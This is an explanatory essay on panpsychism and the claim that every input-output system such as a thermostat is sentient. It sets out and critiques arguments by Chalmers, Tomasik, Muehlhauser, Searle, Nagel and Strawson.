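# Panpsychism and the claim that every system with inputs and outputs is sentient

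## What panpsychism and the input–output thesis claim

Panpsychism is the view that experience is a basic feature of nature and occurs throughout the natural world. Philosophers have held versions of it since ancient Greece. Interest in it has revived since the 1990s, mainly among philosophers dissatisfied with both physicalism (the view that everything, minds included, is physical) and dualism (the view that mind and matter are different kinds of thing). The input–output thesis is the separate claim that every system that turns inputs into outputs has some experience, however slight. It would apply to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature by switching a heater on or off. Writers often treat the two as one view, though a person can accept either and reject the other.

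### Experience, sentience and valence

"Experience" here means the same as "phenomenal consciousness". The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, illustrated it with the felt quality of redness, the sound of a clarinet, the smell of mothballs, pain, and the feel of an emotion. There is "something it is like" to be in each of these states, a phrase Chalmers took from Thomas Nagel. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature.

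"Conscious" can also mean awake, paying attention or able to report what one sees, but this definition requires only experience. A being could have experience without language, thought or any idea of itself. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers imagined a creature so damaged that it could register only the difference between hot and cold. If it still felt that difference, it would have experience.

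"Sentience", from the Latin *sentire*, to feel, has two senses in the literature, both described in *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022). In the wide sense, it is the capacity for any experience. In the narrow sense, it is the capacity for valenced experience, such as pleasure or pain, which Birch described in an interview with 80,000 Hours as "anything that feels bad or feels good".

The difference between the two senses of "sentient" matters in ethics. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) distinguishes broad sentientism, on which any being that can have felt experience has interests worthy of moral consideration, from narrow sentientism, on which the being must also be capable of pleasure and pain. If a thermostat had a faint experience of hot and cold but found neither pleasant nor unpleasant, it would have a moral claim only on the broad view. The claim that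 every system with inputs and outputs is sentient uses the word in the wide sense, which requires only felt experience, so it does not imply that thermostats suffer.

### Three claims about how far experience extends

Most present-day panpsychists defend a weaker claim than the word's literal meaning, which is that everything has a mind. In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) defined the view as the thesis that some fundamental physical entities have mental states. It would be true if quarks or photons had mental states, and he noted that panpsychists need not believe that the number two, the Eiffel tower or the city of Canberra has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* adds that the basic things with mentality must be of kinds found in all material objects. Some panpsychists instead hold that the fundamental thing that has experience is the universe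 as a whole, but the version that starts from particles is more familiar.

Panpsychism is a claim about experience, not thought. It holds that experience grows simpler from humans to horses to mice, and continues to do so down to the basic constituents of matter, whose experience is extremely rudimentary. Critics sometimes caricature panpsychism as the belief that electrons have hopes, but hardly anyone in the current debate ascribes hopes, or any other attitude towards a proposition, to particles.

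The input–output thesis starts instead from what a system does. In his commentary on small artificial neural networks, Chalmers observed that such a network does much the same thing as a thermostat, which is to take an input, quickly transform it and produce an output. He thought it "just possible" that there is something it is like to be either, partly because the abilities a thermostat most obviously lacks, such as language and introspection, do not seem necessary for a dog to have experiences. His claim is much more cautious than the thesis. Brian Tomasik took a different approach and came close to the thesis in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, where he described consciousness as the first-person view of certain kinds of computation, such as those by which a brain processes inputs and produces behaviour.

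A still stronger claim is that every object has experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* describes philosophers who ascribe some mind-like quality to every object, every part of an object and every system of objects, so that a forest would have one as well as each tree. According to the same article, most panpsychists in history held that all things possess mind, and the exceptions are chiefly followers of Alfred North Whitehead. These "process" philosophers count animals, cells, molecules and atoms as genuine individuals with experience, but regard a rock or a table as only a collection of such individuals. The two encyclopedias differ over what a typical panpsychist believes, in large part because the Stanford article takes its definition from contemporary debate. From here on, "panpsychism" means the contemporary view about basic constituents.

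Four examples show how the claims differ.

| | Panpsychism | Input–output thesis | Every object has experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Yes, if electrons are among the basic things with experience | Only if its responses to forces count as outputs | Yes |
| Thermostat | Its basic parts do; the whole may not | Yes | Yes |
| Rock | Its basic parts do; the whole may not | No, on the ordinary reading of "input" and "output" | Yes |
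| Dog | Its basic parts do; the whole is a further question | Yes | Yes |

Panpsychists believe that dogs are conscious mostly for the same reasons as everyone else, such as a dog's behaviour and nervous system, rather than because they think the particles in a dog have experience. They think the same of the particles in the dog's bowl. On this view, the dog differs from the bowl because it is a subject, a thing that has experiences as a whole. The best-known difficulty for panpsychism, called the combination problem, is explaining how many small subjects could make up a large one.

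Writers are most often misread on the case of the rock. Chalmers is sympathetic to panpsychism, but he wrote that it is not "strictly accurate" to say that rocks have experiences. Murphy (2019), in *David Chalmers*, quotes this sentence and finds it oddly diplomatic. Beren (2025), in *Thoughts On AI Consciousness*, wrote that a rock has no sensory inputs and no actions as outputs. If that is right, the input–output thesis does not apply to it. Beren was willing to speak of a phenomenology for everything in the universe, but held that a rock's is empty. Excluding rocks from the thesis depends on reading "input" and "output" in their ordinary sense. A rock warms in the sun and gives off heat at night, and if that counted as input and output, the thesis would be very close to the claim that every object has experience.

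Logically, the claim about every object is the strongest of the three. If it is true, electrons have experience and so do thermostats. Panpsychism and the input–output thesis are independent of each other. A panpsychist can hold that a thermostat is a heap of experiencing particles with no experience of its own. In the other direction, someone can hold that experience arises wherever there is processing of the right sort and that particles on their own have none. The economist Robin Hanson takes a position of this second type in the Overcoming Bias post *Only Physics Computes*. His rule is that every feeling a physical system computes is a feeling it really has, and he denies that this makes all electrons feel. (The rule is narrower than the input–output thesis, because a thermostat may compute no feelings.)

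Loose wording hides these differences even in academic work. The abstract of Chalmers's 2013 lecture describes panpsychism as the thesis that everything is conscious, "or at least that fundamental physical entities are conscious", which combines the strongest claim with a much weaker one. The abstract of *Contemporary Panpsychism* describes experience as a fundamental force "intrinsic to literally everything". This could mean that every object contains experience or that every object itself has experience, and the rock has a point of view only on the second reading.

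### The hard problem and the pretty hard problem

Panpsychism is a response to what Chalmers called the hard problem of consciousness. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining how a system tells stimuli apart, integrates information, reports its own states, directs its attention, or differs when awake from when asleep. He called these easy because scientists know what an answer would look like, though he expected the answers to take a century or two of difficult work. Each problem is about how a system performs a function, which scientists can explain by finding the mechanism that performs it. Chalmers compared this to genetics. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it to the next generation, there was nothing left to explain about how DNA is a gene, because being a gene is nothing more than performing that function.

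The objection does make sense for experience. Suppose that neuroscientists had explained how the visual system detects light of a certain wavelength, classifies it and makes the result available for speech and action. One could still ask why this process comes with a sensation of red rather than no feeling at all. The hard problem is to explain why any physical process is accompanied by experience. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness. Such oscillations might bind the colour and shape of an object into one representation. Chalmers granted that this could explain binding, but replied that the oscillations do not explain why bound information should be felt.

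Not every philosopher agrees that a hard problem exists. Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.4% of the 998 who answered this question accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem, and 29.8% rejected it or leaned against it. The second group lacks one of the main motives for panpsychism.

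A different question is which complex systems are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), named this the "pretty hard problem". A solution would be a criterion for deciding, from a system's physical organisation, whether it is conscious. Aaronson thinks no scientific theory could solve the hard problem, since for any set of physical facts one can imagine a world with those facts and no experience. He knows of no such argument against solving the pretty hard problem.

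Aaronson also proposed a test: a good criterion for consciousness should agree with common sense where common sense is clear. Most humans are conscious, dogs and horses are conscious but less so, rocks, livers and colonies of bacteria are not or hardly conscious, and a roomful of people has no additional mind of its own. Only if a criterion fits these cases could anyone trust it for an octopus or a fetus. The test is weak because it treats intuitions as data, but Aaronson relies on them because he sees almost nothing else to rely on. In his slides for *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), he noted that there is no independent "consciousness-meter" to check a theory's predictions against.

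The Experience Machines post *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?* answers its title question with "surprisingly little", because the pretty hard problem remains however one answers the hard problem. A physicalist must find out which physical processes are, or constitute, consciousness, and a dualist must find out which ones accompany it. A panpsychist already believes that particles are conscious, but must still find out which arrangements of them combine into a single experience. The post quotes the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, who holds that brains are conscious as wholes, that tables and chairs are probably "mere collections of conscious particles", and that insects, jellyfish and plants are open cases.

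The input–output thesis, by contrast, answers the pretty hard problem directly, counting very many systems as conscious, but does nothing to solve the hard problem. Chalmers made this point about his own thermostat example, noting that even if such simple systems are conscious, this does not explain why their processing comes with experience. The thesis also does not clearly fail Aaronson's test, since he wrote that it "would be fine" for a theory to make simple devices slightly conscious. He objected to integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a measure of how interconnected a system is, because it makes some trivial devices far more conscious than people. The input–output thesis by itself does not specify how conscious each system is, so a defender still has to explain why a thermostat is only slightly conscious.

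### Who has held panpsychism

Thales, in the sixth century BCE, credited magnets with a soul because they move iron, and Anaxagoras denied that anything truly new can emerge from simpler elements. Historians disagree about how many of the Presocratics were panpsychists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Empedocles as one, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats him as a reductionist. Francesco Patrizi coined the word "panpsychism" in the sixteenth century. In the seventeenth, Spinoza took mind and matter to be two aspects of one substance, and Leibniz held that the world consists of simple, mind-like units he called monads. Panpsychism peaked in the nineteenth century, when its adherents included Gustav Fechner, Wilhelm Wundt, Josiah Royce and William James, although James also wrote the objections that led to the combination problem. Whitehead developed the most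 elaborate twentieth-century version, in which the world consists of events that each have a trace of mentality. From the 1930s, physicalism and a general distrust of metaphysics made the view unpopular. Nagel published an argument for it in 1979, Chalmers treated it sympathetically in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), and a growing minority of analytic philosophers has taken it up since.

Panpsychism is still a small minority view. In the 2020 survey, 7.55% of the 1,020 philosophers who answered the question on consciousness accepted or leaned towards it, against 33.0% for functionalism (the view that mental states are defined by what they do) and 22.0% for dualism. The panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff, in *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, noted that panpsychism had not featured in the 2009 survey and concluded that it had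 gone from a view hardly anyone took seriously to a standard option. The literature supports his conclusion better than the survey does, because the 2009 survey had no question on theories of consciousness, so the two surveys cannot show how far support has grown.

When asked in the 2020 survey which groups have some conscious members, 88.6% of respondents accepted or leaned towards cats, 34.5% flies, 7.2% plants and only 2.0% particles. By these figures, most of those who favoured panpsychism did not accept or lean towards the view that some particles are conscious. Not all respondents answered both questions, which may account for part of the gap. Some panpsychists may instead ascribe experience to the universe as a whole, or to basic entities that they would not call particles.

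### What "default" means

Several writers present panpsychism, or something near it, as the default view to hold or act on when no evidence decides the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends extending any theory of mind to all things "until demonstrated otherwise". Hanson argues in the Overcoming Bias post *No new physics consciousness* that no physical observation could reveal which systems really feel. That leaves only one's prior, the degree of belief one has before any evidence, and he puts his "near panpsychism" because he expects the true rule for which systems feel to be simple. A reader replied that Hanson's rule covers only systems with brains that calculate what they would feel, whereas panpsychists usually include electrons. The reader was right about the label, and the point matters for any default, because presuming that basic matter has experience would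 not settle whether a thermostat does.

Belief and action can also call for different defaults. Browning and Birch recommend precaution in policy towards fish and invertebrates while the animals' sentience remains uncertain. A cook who follows that advice may spare a crab a possibly painful death without believing the crab can feel pain.

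## The argument from thermostats and other simple systems

Chalmers gave the best-known argument for experience in a thermostat in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. He starts from animals that most people already believe to be conscious and rejects, one by one, the abilities that experience might seem to require. The philosopher Dan Lloyd had tried to reduce the processing behind conscious experience to very simple elements, using connectionist networks, in which simple units pass signals to one another. One of these was NETtalk, which captured distinctions between the sounds of English. Chalmers thought it arbitrary to stop there. If a network with five units can help explain consciousness, a network with one unit should too, and a thermostat is much like a one-unit network.

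### From dogs to thermostats

Chalmers began with Lloyd's own standards. Lloyd required that the world as a system represents it have a structure similar to the world as people experience it. NETtalk meets this requirement for English sounds, and a thermostat meets it for temperature because it distinguishes hot from cold. Lloyd also emphasized that a network can represent several pieces of information in overlapping patterns across the same units. A single unit cannot do this. Chalmers suggested that a network with two units could, and called it the "superthermostat", but he doubted that experience requires any overlap. A person looking at a Tudor cottage experiences many aspects of it at once, but the simplest experience might contain only heat or cold.

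Chalmers considered what kind of processing experience requires. The traditional answer is the ability to report it, but dogs and cats cannot report anything and still seem to have experience. A weaker requirement is introspection, the ability to think about one's own mental states. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious only if whoever has it also has a thought about it. Lloyd objected that this leads to an infinite regress, with each thought requiring another. Chalmers disagreed, because the further thought need not be conscious. He still doubted the view, since people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about that experience, and a dog might see without any concept of seeing.

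Complexity is another common answer. Chalmers replied that complexity alone explains nothing. Living things have to be complex because adaptation and reproduction require it. If experience also requires complexity, the complexity must likewise make possible some function that experience depends on, and he could not find one. The most essential feature of human colour vision seemed to be that the visual system tells colours apart and makes the result available for controlling behaviour, and a thermostat does something similar with temperature.

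The argument has six steps:

1. Dogs and cats have experience.
2. They cannot report it and may be unable to introspect, so experience requires neither ability.
3. Complexity matters only if it makes possible some function that experience requires.
4. The only function that experience clearly seems to require is telling stimuli apart and using the result to control behaviour.
5. A thermostat tells temperatures apart and uses the result to control a heater.
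6. So there might be something it is like to be a thermostat.

Few people would dispute that dogs and cats have experience. Defenders of the higher-order view could answer the claim about introspection by saying that dogs have simple thoughts about their own states, or that dogs lack experience. The claim about complexity is hard to reject, because anyone who rejects it has to explain why complexity should matter apart from its effects.

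A thermostat does have inputs and outputs, but it differs greatly from an animal that has them. A dog that sees a ball can chase it, avoid it, remember where it rolled or ignore it in favour of food. Chalmers described the information in colour vision as available to "the overall system". A thermostat is little more than a switch, so it has hardly any overall system for the information to be available to.

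The argument depends mostly on step 4, but failing to find a further requirement for experience does not show that none exists. Fires needed oxygen long before any chemist had identified it. Something can also be necessary for experience without being sufficient for it. Even if every conscious creature tells stimuli apart and acts on the result, some things may do both without any experience, as the brain itself appears to do in much of its unconscious processing.

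Chalmers concluded only that experience in a thermostat was "just possible". The argument supports that conclusion reasonably well, since someone who does not know what experience requires cannot be certain that a thermostat lacks it. The input–output thesis needs a much stronger premise, that telling stimuli apart and acting on the result is always enough for experience. Chalmers does not argue for that premise in his commentary.

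Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and offered it only as a model of experience. Chalmers found this harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk is conscious, because a model has to explain what it models, and the network does not address the hard problem. He thought a larger network would explain more abilities but still not address the problem, which is just easier to see when the network is small.

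### Information with two aspects

The commentary used the thermostat to challenge someone else's theory, but Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, included it in his own theory, which was based on information. He took his idea of information from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for whom information involves one state out of a range of possible states. To identify information in physical objects, Chalmers borrowed the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's phrase "a difference that makes a difference". A light switch can rest in many positions, but it counts as having two states because its position affects only whether the lamp is on or off. Chalmers's thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action.

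Shannon measured the amount of information in bits. One of *n* possible states carries log₂ *n* bits, so the switch, with two states, carries one bit, and the thermostat, with three, carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Chalmers was less interested in the amount than in the states and how they relate to one another.

Experiences also form ranges of possible states. Simple colour experiences vary along three dimensions, so each shade has a place in a three-dimensional space. People can match colours and describe one as darker than another, so their brains must preserve the same structure. Chalmers found in every case he examined that the brain processes beneath an experience share its structure. He proposed as a basic law that information has both a physical aspect and an experiential aspect, which he called the double-aspect principle.

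According to Chalmers's principle, every experience corresponds to an information state that also exists physically in the brain, but he claimed only that "at least some" physical information has an experiential aspect. A thermostat has experience if its information is of the right kind. If all information has an experiential aspect, then a thermostat has experience, and experience is extremely common, because on his definition there is information wherever one thing affects another.

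Chalmers had no proof of the principle, but he offered some indirect support, the most interesting of which concerns why people believe they are conscious. When someone sees red, the parts of the brain that produce speech have access only to a position in the space of colours, not to the wavelength of the light or the firing of particular neurons. The person can therefore say little about how red differs from green except that the two look different. Chalmers suggested that if information states explain why people talk about indescribable qualities, they may also be the basis of those qualities. This is some reason to connect information with experience in creatures that make judgements about their own perception. It gives little support to the claim that a thermostat has experiences, because a thermostat makes no such judgements.

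The case for the thermostat depends largely on a series of comparisons. A mouse can distinguish fewer things than a human can, and presumably has simpler experiences. The same reasoning applies to lizards, fish, slugs, small networks and finally thermostats. If experience stopped somewhere along the way, Chalmers argued, either fairly rich experience would give way to none in a single step, or experience would fade faster than perception, leaving some animals with detailed perception and hardly any inner life. He found both possibilities odd, and thought it at least as natural for the simplest perception to come with the simplest experience.

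Experience could instead grow simpler in step with perception and run out somewhere between a slug and a thermostat. Neither of the two odd things would then happen, because very little experience would remain to be lost. Chalmers replied that any particular stopping point would seem arbitrary, and that a theory without one is simpler. He also found it implausible that a system could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. He added that other fundamental properties occur throughout the universe, so experience should too if it is fundamental. That argument won't persuade anyone who thinks experience depends entirely on more basic physical facts.

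Chalmers also tried to make the idea of a conscious thermostat seem less absurd. He argued that although we understand thermostats completely and see no place in them for experience, a complete account of the processing in a brain would not reveal one either. Nor does the fact that we can build a thermostat without adding consciousness show that it has none, since parents do not add consciousness as a separate ingredient when they have a child. He first compared what a thermostat might experience in its three states to seeing only black, white or grey, but withdrew the comparison because a visual field has too much structure. He settled on an unarticulated "flash", with no thought and no idea of a self.

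Chalmers discussed ways of limiting the principle, for example to information that a system amplifies until it has large effects, or to certain kinds of active causation. He guessed that some such limit exists but that thermostats might still fall within it. The double-aspect view underlies the most detailed case for conscious thermostats, but Chalmers pointed out in a later reply to critics on his website that his book describes the view as more likely wrong than right.

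### Tomasik's argument from computation

Brian Tomasik reached a more sweeping conclusion from nearly opposite assumptions. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he assumed that human consciousness consists entirely of physical operations in the brain. He imagined describing every detail of a working brain to a stranger without using words such as "vision", "awareness" or "feeling". The stranger would very likely take it for an automaton with no inner life. Because the brain is conscious, Tomasik concluded that people's ordinary ideas of what consciousness looks like from the outside must be badly wrong. Someone who says that an insect merely reacts automatically is describing it much as the stranger would describe a human.

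The thought experiment weakens both confident denials and confident attributions of consciousness. If people cannot recognise consciousness from a physical description, they cannot recognise it in a thermostat either. To reach his conclusion, Tomasik also needed a very broad definition of computation. He counted any lawlike passage from input conditions to output conditions, whether or not a digital computer could perform it. All physical processes are computations under this definition, including those in a rock.

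Tomasik saw no sharp break between the brain's computations and others. Some information in the brain spreads widely and becomes available to memory and speech, while some stays local, but the difference is one of degree. He also did not think that particular brain structures could be decisive, since a different mechanism might do the same job. He therefore treated "conscious" as a word for a cluster of similar things, with human brains near the centre and everything else at some finite distance from it.

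His argument also fits into numbered steps:

1. Human consciousness is nothing more than certain physical processes in the brain.
2. Every physical process is a computation, in the sense of a lawlike passage from input conditions to output conditions.
3. No sharp break separates the computations in human brains from all the others.
4. A thing is conscious to the degree that it resembles the clearest cases of consciousness, and everything resembles them to some degree.
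5. So everything is conscious to some degree.

The opening premise is physicalism, which Chalmers rejects. The premise that every process is a computation is true by Tomasik's definition, and for that reason it is no evidence about consciousness. It also removes the distinction between a thermostat and a rock, so Tomasik's conclusion goes further than the input–output thesis. (Critics of such broad definitions complain that on them everything computes everything.)

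The claim that there is no sharp break rests partly on a judgement about which differences matter. Tomasik mentioned one possible break, between systems that are Turing-complete and those that are not. A Turing-complete system could carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough memory and time. He was sceptical of tying subjective experience to a technical idea from computer science. The boundary seemed to him to be the wrong one, but he did not deny that it existed.

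Tomasik (2014) called present-day personal computers "marginally sentient" because they combine many functions that brains also have. An operating system divides processing time among programs, much as attention selects among stimuli. It keeps some information in working memory and some in long-term storage, monitors its own performance and shuts down programs that stop responding. He thought an operating system from 1995 was closer to a brain in this respect than an image classifier from 2015, which might use more advanced techniques but performs only one task. By the same standard, a thermostat would be far less sentient than a personal computer.

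Several of these parallels depend largely on word choice. A laptop's "sleep" is a power-saving mode, and its log files resemble memories only in that both are records. Tomasik acknowledged that an ordinary laptop does not learn from reward and punishment, and that it is unclear what it could want or what would make it suffer. He also gave a good reason to trust this comparison less than one with animals, which share much of their brain structure and chemistry with humans and are therefore more likely to have any ingredient of sentience that scientists have so far missed.

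### A further fact or a choice of words

Chalmers and Tomasik mean different things when they say that a thermostat might be conscious. Suppose that two people know every physical fact about a thermostat and agree on how to use the word "conscious", but only one believes that it has experience. Chalmers would say that one of them is wrong, because whether the thermostat feels anything is a fact beyond the physical ones, and depends on laws connecting physical processes with experience. Tomasik would say that they have nothing left to disagree about.

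Tomasik thinks the meaning of "conscious" is partly up to us. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he described attributions of consciousness as "a kind of poetry" and proposed that people call a process conscious to the degree that they feel moral concern for it. He was answering an objection from Augustine Lee, who had pointed out that a car can drive but its steering wheel cannot drive by itself. Lee argued that simple physical processes might likewise be parts of conscious systems without being conscious themselves. Tomasik accepted this as a valid point, but replied that if driving were morally important, we would decide how much the steering wheel mattered and then ascribe that much driving to it.

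This reply keeps the conclusion but makes it much weaker. Most people who wonder whether a thermostat has experience want to know whether it feels anything, and they expect the answer to help them decide whether to care about it. The answer cannot help them decide if the degree of concern determines the degree of consciousness. The rule can also conflict with Tomasik's other standard, similarity to clear cases. A person might feel strong concern for a doll and none for a computer, even though Tomasik thinks the computer has far more in common with a brain.

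A system's similarity to humans can still, by itself, give some reason for moral concern. Tomasik argued that pain in humans consists of operations such as classifying a stimulus as bad, avoiding it and forming unpleasant memories of it. Anyone who objects to these operations in humans has some reason to object to them elsewhere. But this reasoning applies only to systems that perform similar operations, and a thermostat does very little of this.

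### Similarity and membership

The sharpest criticism of Tomasik's argument came from Luke Muehlhauser, who shared most of Tomasik's assumptions. Muehlhauser was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which beings deserve moral concern. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser, 2017), he assumed physicalism and functionalism and expected the boundary of consciousness to be fuzzy, like that of life, but he thought insects were unlikely to be conscious.

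The two men discussed their disagreement in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016). They agreed that consciousness varies along many dimensions and has no sharp dividing line. Muehlhauser held that a system still needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to be conscious at all. Tomasik held that each such feature adds to a system's degree of consciousness, which is never zero. He said that a human might fit the concept "conscious" at 99% and an electron at about 0.01%, and that a turtle might fit the concept "mammal" at 0.1%.

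Muehlhauser replied that nobody uses other concepts this way. "Furniture" has no precise boundary, but an electron is not even slightly furniture. A person who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel slightly fond of sea slugs. By Tomasik's method, everything would belong to every category to some extent. Muehlhauser described this kind of panpsychism as an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

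Let *d* be a thing's distance from the centre of a concept. Tomasik took degree of fit to correspond to the inverse of that distance, so it shrinks like 1/*d* and never reaches zero. But degree of fit could also fall steadily as 1 − *d*/*r*, reach zero at some distance *r*, and stay there beyond it. Both formulas allow borderline cases and neither has a sudden jump, but under the second an electron can have no consciousness at all. The conclusion that everything is slightly conscious therefore depends on choosing the first formula, and that choice does not follow from consciousness being gradual.

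Tomasik granted that in ordinary conversation people classify a thing by the nearest concept, but he thought that tiny degrees of fit could matter to an agent that tries to maximise something. For example, an agent whose only goal was to make as many tables as possible would need to decide how much an electron counts as a table. If an electron counted even slightly, enough electrons would be worth more to the agent than one ordinary table. There are about 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe, so if each had a tiny moral weight, their combined weight might be important.

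The example shows how much depends on whether the degree is exactly zero, but it gives no reason to think the degree is above zero. A table-maker whose concept of a table excluded electrons would ignore them however many there were. According to the notes, Tomasik himself disliked the idea that suffering in fundamental physics could dominate his moral thinking, and he gave some weight to other theories. Also according to the notes, he and Muehlhauser might reach similar practical conclusions if he rounded very small weights down to zero.

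### The comparison with life

Life is a useful test for both arguments because its physical basis is gradual, yet thermostats are plainly not alive. Biologists disagree about viruses, which have genes and evolve but have no cells or metabolism of their own. Such hard cases do not make a thermostat slightly alive. Similarly, consciousness might diminish gradually across animals and be entirely absent from thermostats.

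Tomasik accepted the comparison and drew the opposite conclusion. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he noted that rocks have regular structure, exchange energy with their surroundings, shrink as they weather and "reproduce" when they split. He wrote that if he valued life for its own sake, he would regard everything as having traces of life. The reply is consistent, but a biologist who accepted it could not usefully call something "alive" without saying how alive it was. Describing a splitting rock as reproducing also leaves out heredity, on which evolution depends.

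In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers considered the objection that a thermostat cannot be conscious because it is not alive. He answered that a silicon copy of a brain's organisation would arguably not be alive either, and yet might be conscious. This answers the objection only for readers who accept that silicon could replace neurons without loss of experience. He could also have replied that life consists of functions such as growth, adaptation and reproduction, so biologists can say what a thermostat lacks, but nobody has produced a similar list for experience. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, by contrast, treats consciousness as an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living. On that view, most things that are not alive have no use for consciousness, and the ability to respond to a stimulus is no reason to ascribe it to them.

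### Searle's criticism of the thermostat

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (Searle, 1997), a review of Chalmers's book, the philosopher John Searle rejected the conscious thermostat. He thought the idea ignored biology, though he did not think it was contradictory. He argued that brains cause consciousness through specific neurobiological processes, whose details scientists do not yet understand. Anything else that causes consciousness must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum that a brain needs. He compared this to replacing a petrol engine with a diesel one, which can work differently but must produce as much power to drive the car as fast. He thought an artificial brain might meet this standard, but the thermostat on his wall did not have nearly enough structure.

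In an exchange of letters, *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997), Chalmers answered that the causal powers Searle demanded were simply the powers to produce consciousness, so the demand was "true, but trivial". He added that whether a thermostat has enough structure was the point in dispute. Searle replied that a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head can remove consciousness by interfering with brain processes, and that thermostats have nothing remotely like those processes. In a further reply on his website, Chalmers agreed that living things with nervous systems are the only systems we know to be conscious, but denied that this shows simpler systems are not.

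Chalmers has the stronger argument for his limited claim. An engineer can measure an engine's power and find it too weak, but there is no comparable way to measure a system's power to cause consciousness, so Searle could not show that a thermostat has too little. Searle's evidence is still relevant, because every confirmed case of consciousness involves a brain, and small changes to a brain can abolish consciousness. Someone who starts from these facts can reasonably consider a conscious thermostat very unlikely without being able to prove it impossible.

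Searle also accused Chalmers of being committed to the view that consciousness is everywhere. Chalmers replied that he was agnostic, which Searle found astonishing from someone who had written a whole section on what it is like to be a thermostat. In the book, Chalmers restricts the double-aspect principle to "at least some" information and describes panpsychism as an open question, which supports his reply. Searle's reading is still understandable, because Chalmers spends most of the section defending the possibility and treats it as no less natural than the alternatives.

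Searle also objected that "thermostat" does not name a type of physical object. One thermostat uses a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, and another uses mercury that expands until it completes a circuit. A person could do the same job by watching a thermometer and switching a furnace on and off. Searle added in the letters that something is a thermostat only to someone who can use it or interpret it as one. Chalmers replied on his website that a system's organisation is an objective matter. He compared information to mass, since everything has some of each, and argued that a system's experience would come from its particular information, just as the sun's strong gravity comes from its particular mass.

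Chalmers can accept the variety of materials, because he held that systems with the same organisation have the same experience whatever they are made of. The person at the furnace is a more difficult case for him, because the path from the temperature through the person to the furnace has the same few states as an ordinary thermostat. If all information had an experiential aspect, this path would have a thermostat's experience in addition to whatever the person was feeling. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers found a similar multiplication of experiences within a single brain harder to accept than experience in a thermostat. This was one of his reasons for thinking that the double-aspect principle needs a limit.

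## The case for experience in basic matter

The two main arguments for panpsychism concern what things consist of and don't depend on inputs or outputs, whereas the case for a conscious thermostat is based on what it does. The first argument for panpsychism is that experience could not arise from matter that wholly lacked it. The second is that physics leaves the inner nature of matter unknown, and that experience is the best available guess at what it is.

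### Nagel's four premises

Thomas Nagel published the modern version of the first argument in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out its premises roughly as follows:

1. Living organisms are complex material systems with no immaterial parts.
2. Mental states are real properties of organisms.
3. All the properties of an organism follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts.
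4. Mental states do not follow intelligibly from an organism's physical properties alone.

A property follows intelligibly if someone who knew enough about the parts could work out why the whole has it, as a chemist can work out why diamond is hard from the way carbon atoms bond. If mental states follow from the properties of the parts, but not from the physical ones, the parts must also have non-physical properties. The first premise extends this conclusion to matter outside brains. The carbon in a slice of bread can end up in someone's brain, so ordinary carbon must already have whatever properties a mind requires.

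Each premise has opponents. Some dualists believe in immaterial souls, and a few philosophers deny that experience is real. Others accept that wholly new properties can appear in complex systems, and many physicalists think that a complete science of the brain would explain experience.

### Strawson on liquidity and experience

Galen Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, drew a stronger conclusion from similar premises. The article appears with seventeen commentaries in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*. Strawson calls himself a physicalist, but in an unusual sense. He holds that everything concrete is physical and that nothing is more certain than the existence of experience, so experience must be physical. He does not think that physics can fully describe it.

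Most physicalists also assume that matter in its basic nature is wholly without experience. Strawson argued that they cannot keep this assumption, because they would then have to say that experience "emerges" when matter forms a brain. The usual example of emergence is liquidity. A single water molecule is not liquid, but many together are, because they slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. Strawson accepted that liquidity emerges this way but denied that this helps explain experience. The behaviour of the molecules and the flow of the water are both matters of shape, size, mass, charge, position and motion, so anyone who understands the first can see why the second occurs, but nothing comparable connects charge and motion with the taste of coffee.

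The alternative is brute emergence, in which a new property appears although nothing about the parts accounts for it. Strawson considered this incoherent because, if experience comes from matter alone, something about matter must be responsible for it. Otherwise, experience would be a miracle every time it occurred.

This is a good objection to a physicalist who says only that experience emerges. It is weaker against a dualist, who can say that a basic law of nature links brain states to experience. Strawson allowed that the fundamental properties of matter might have no further explanation, and the dualist can say the same of this law. Experience would then depend on the law as well as on matter, so Strawson's principle would not apply.

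Strawson also compared the emergence of experience with the emergence of space from things that are not in space, which he thought plainly impossible. He knew that some physicists take this idea seriously, but wrote that if they proved right, it would show only that the comparison was poor. The comparison gives his argument little support, since he would not have let it count against him. He admitted that he was relying on gut feeling here.

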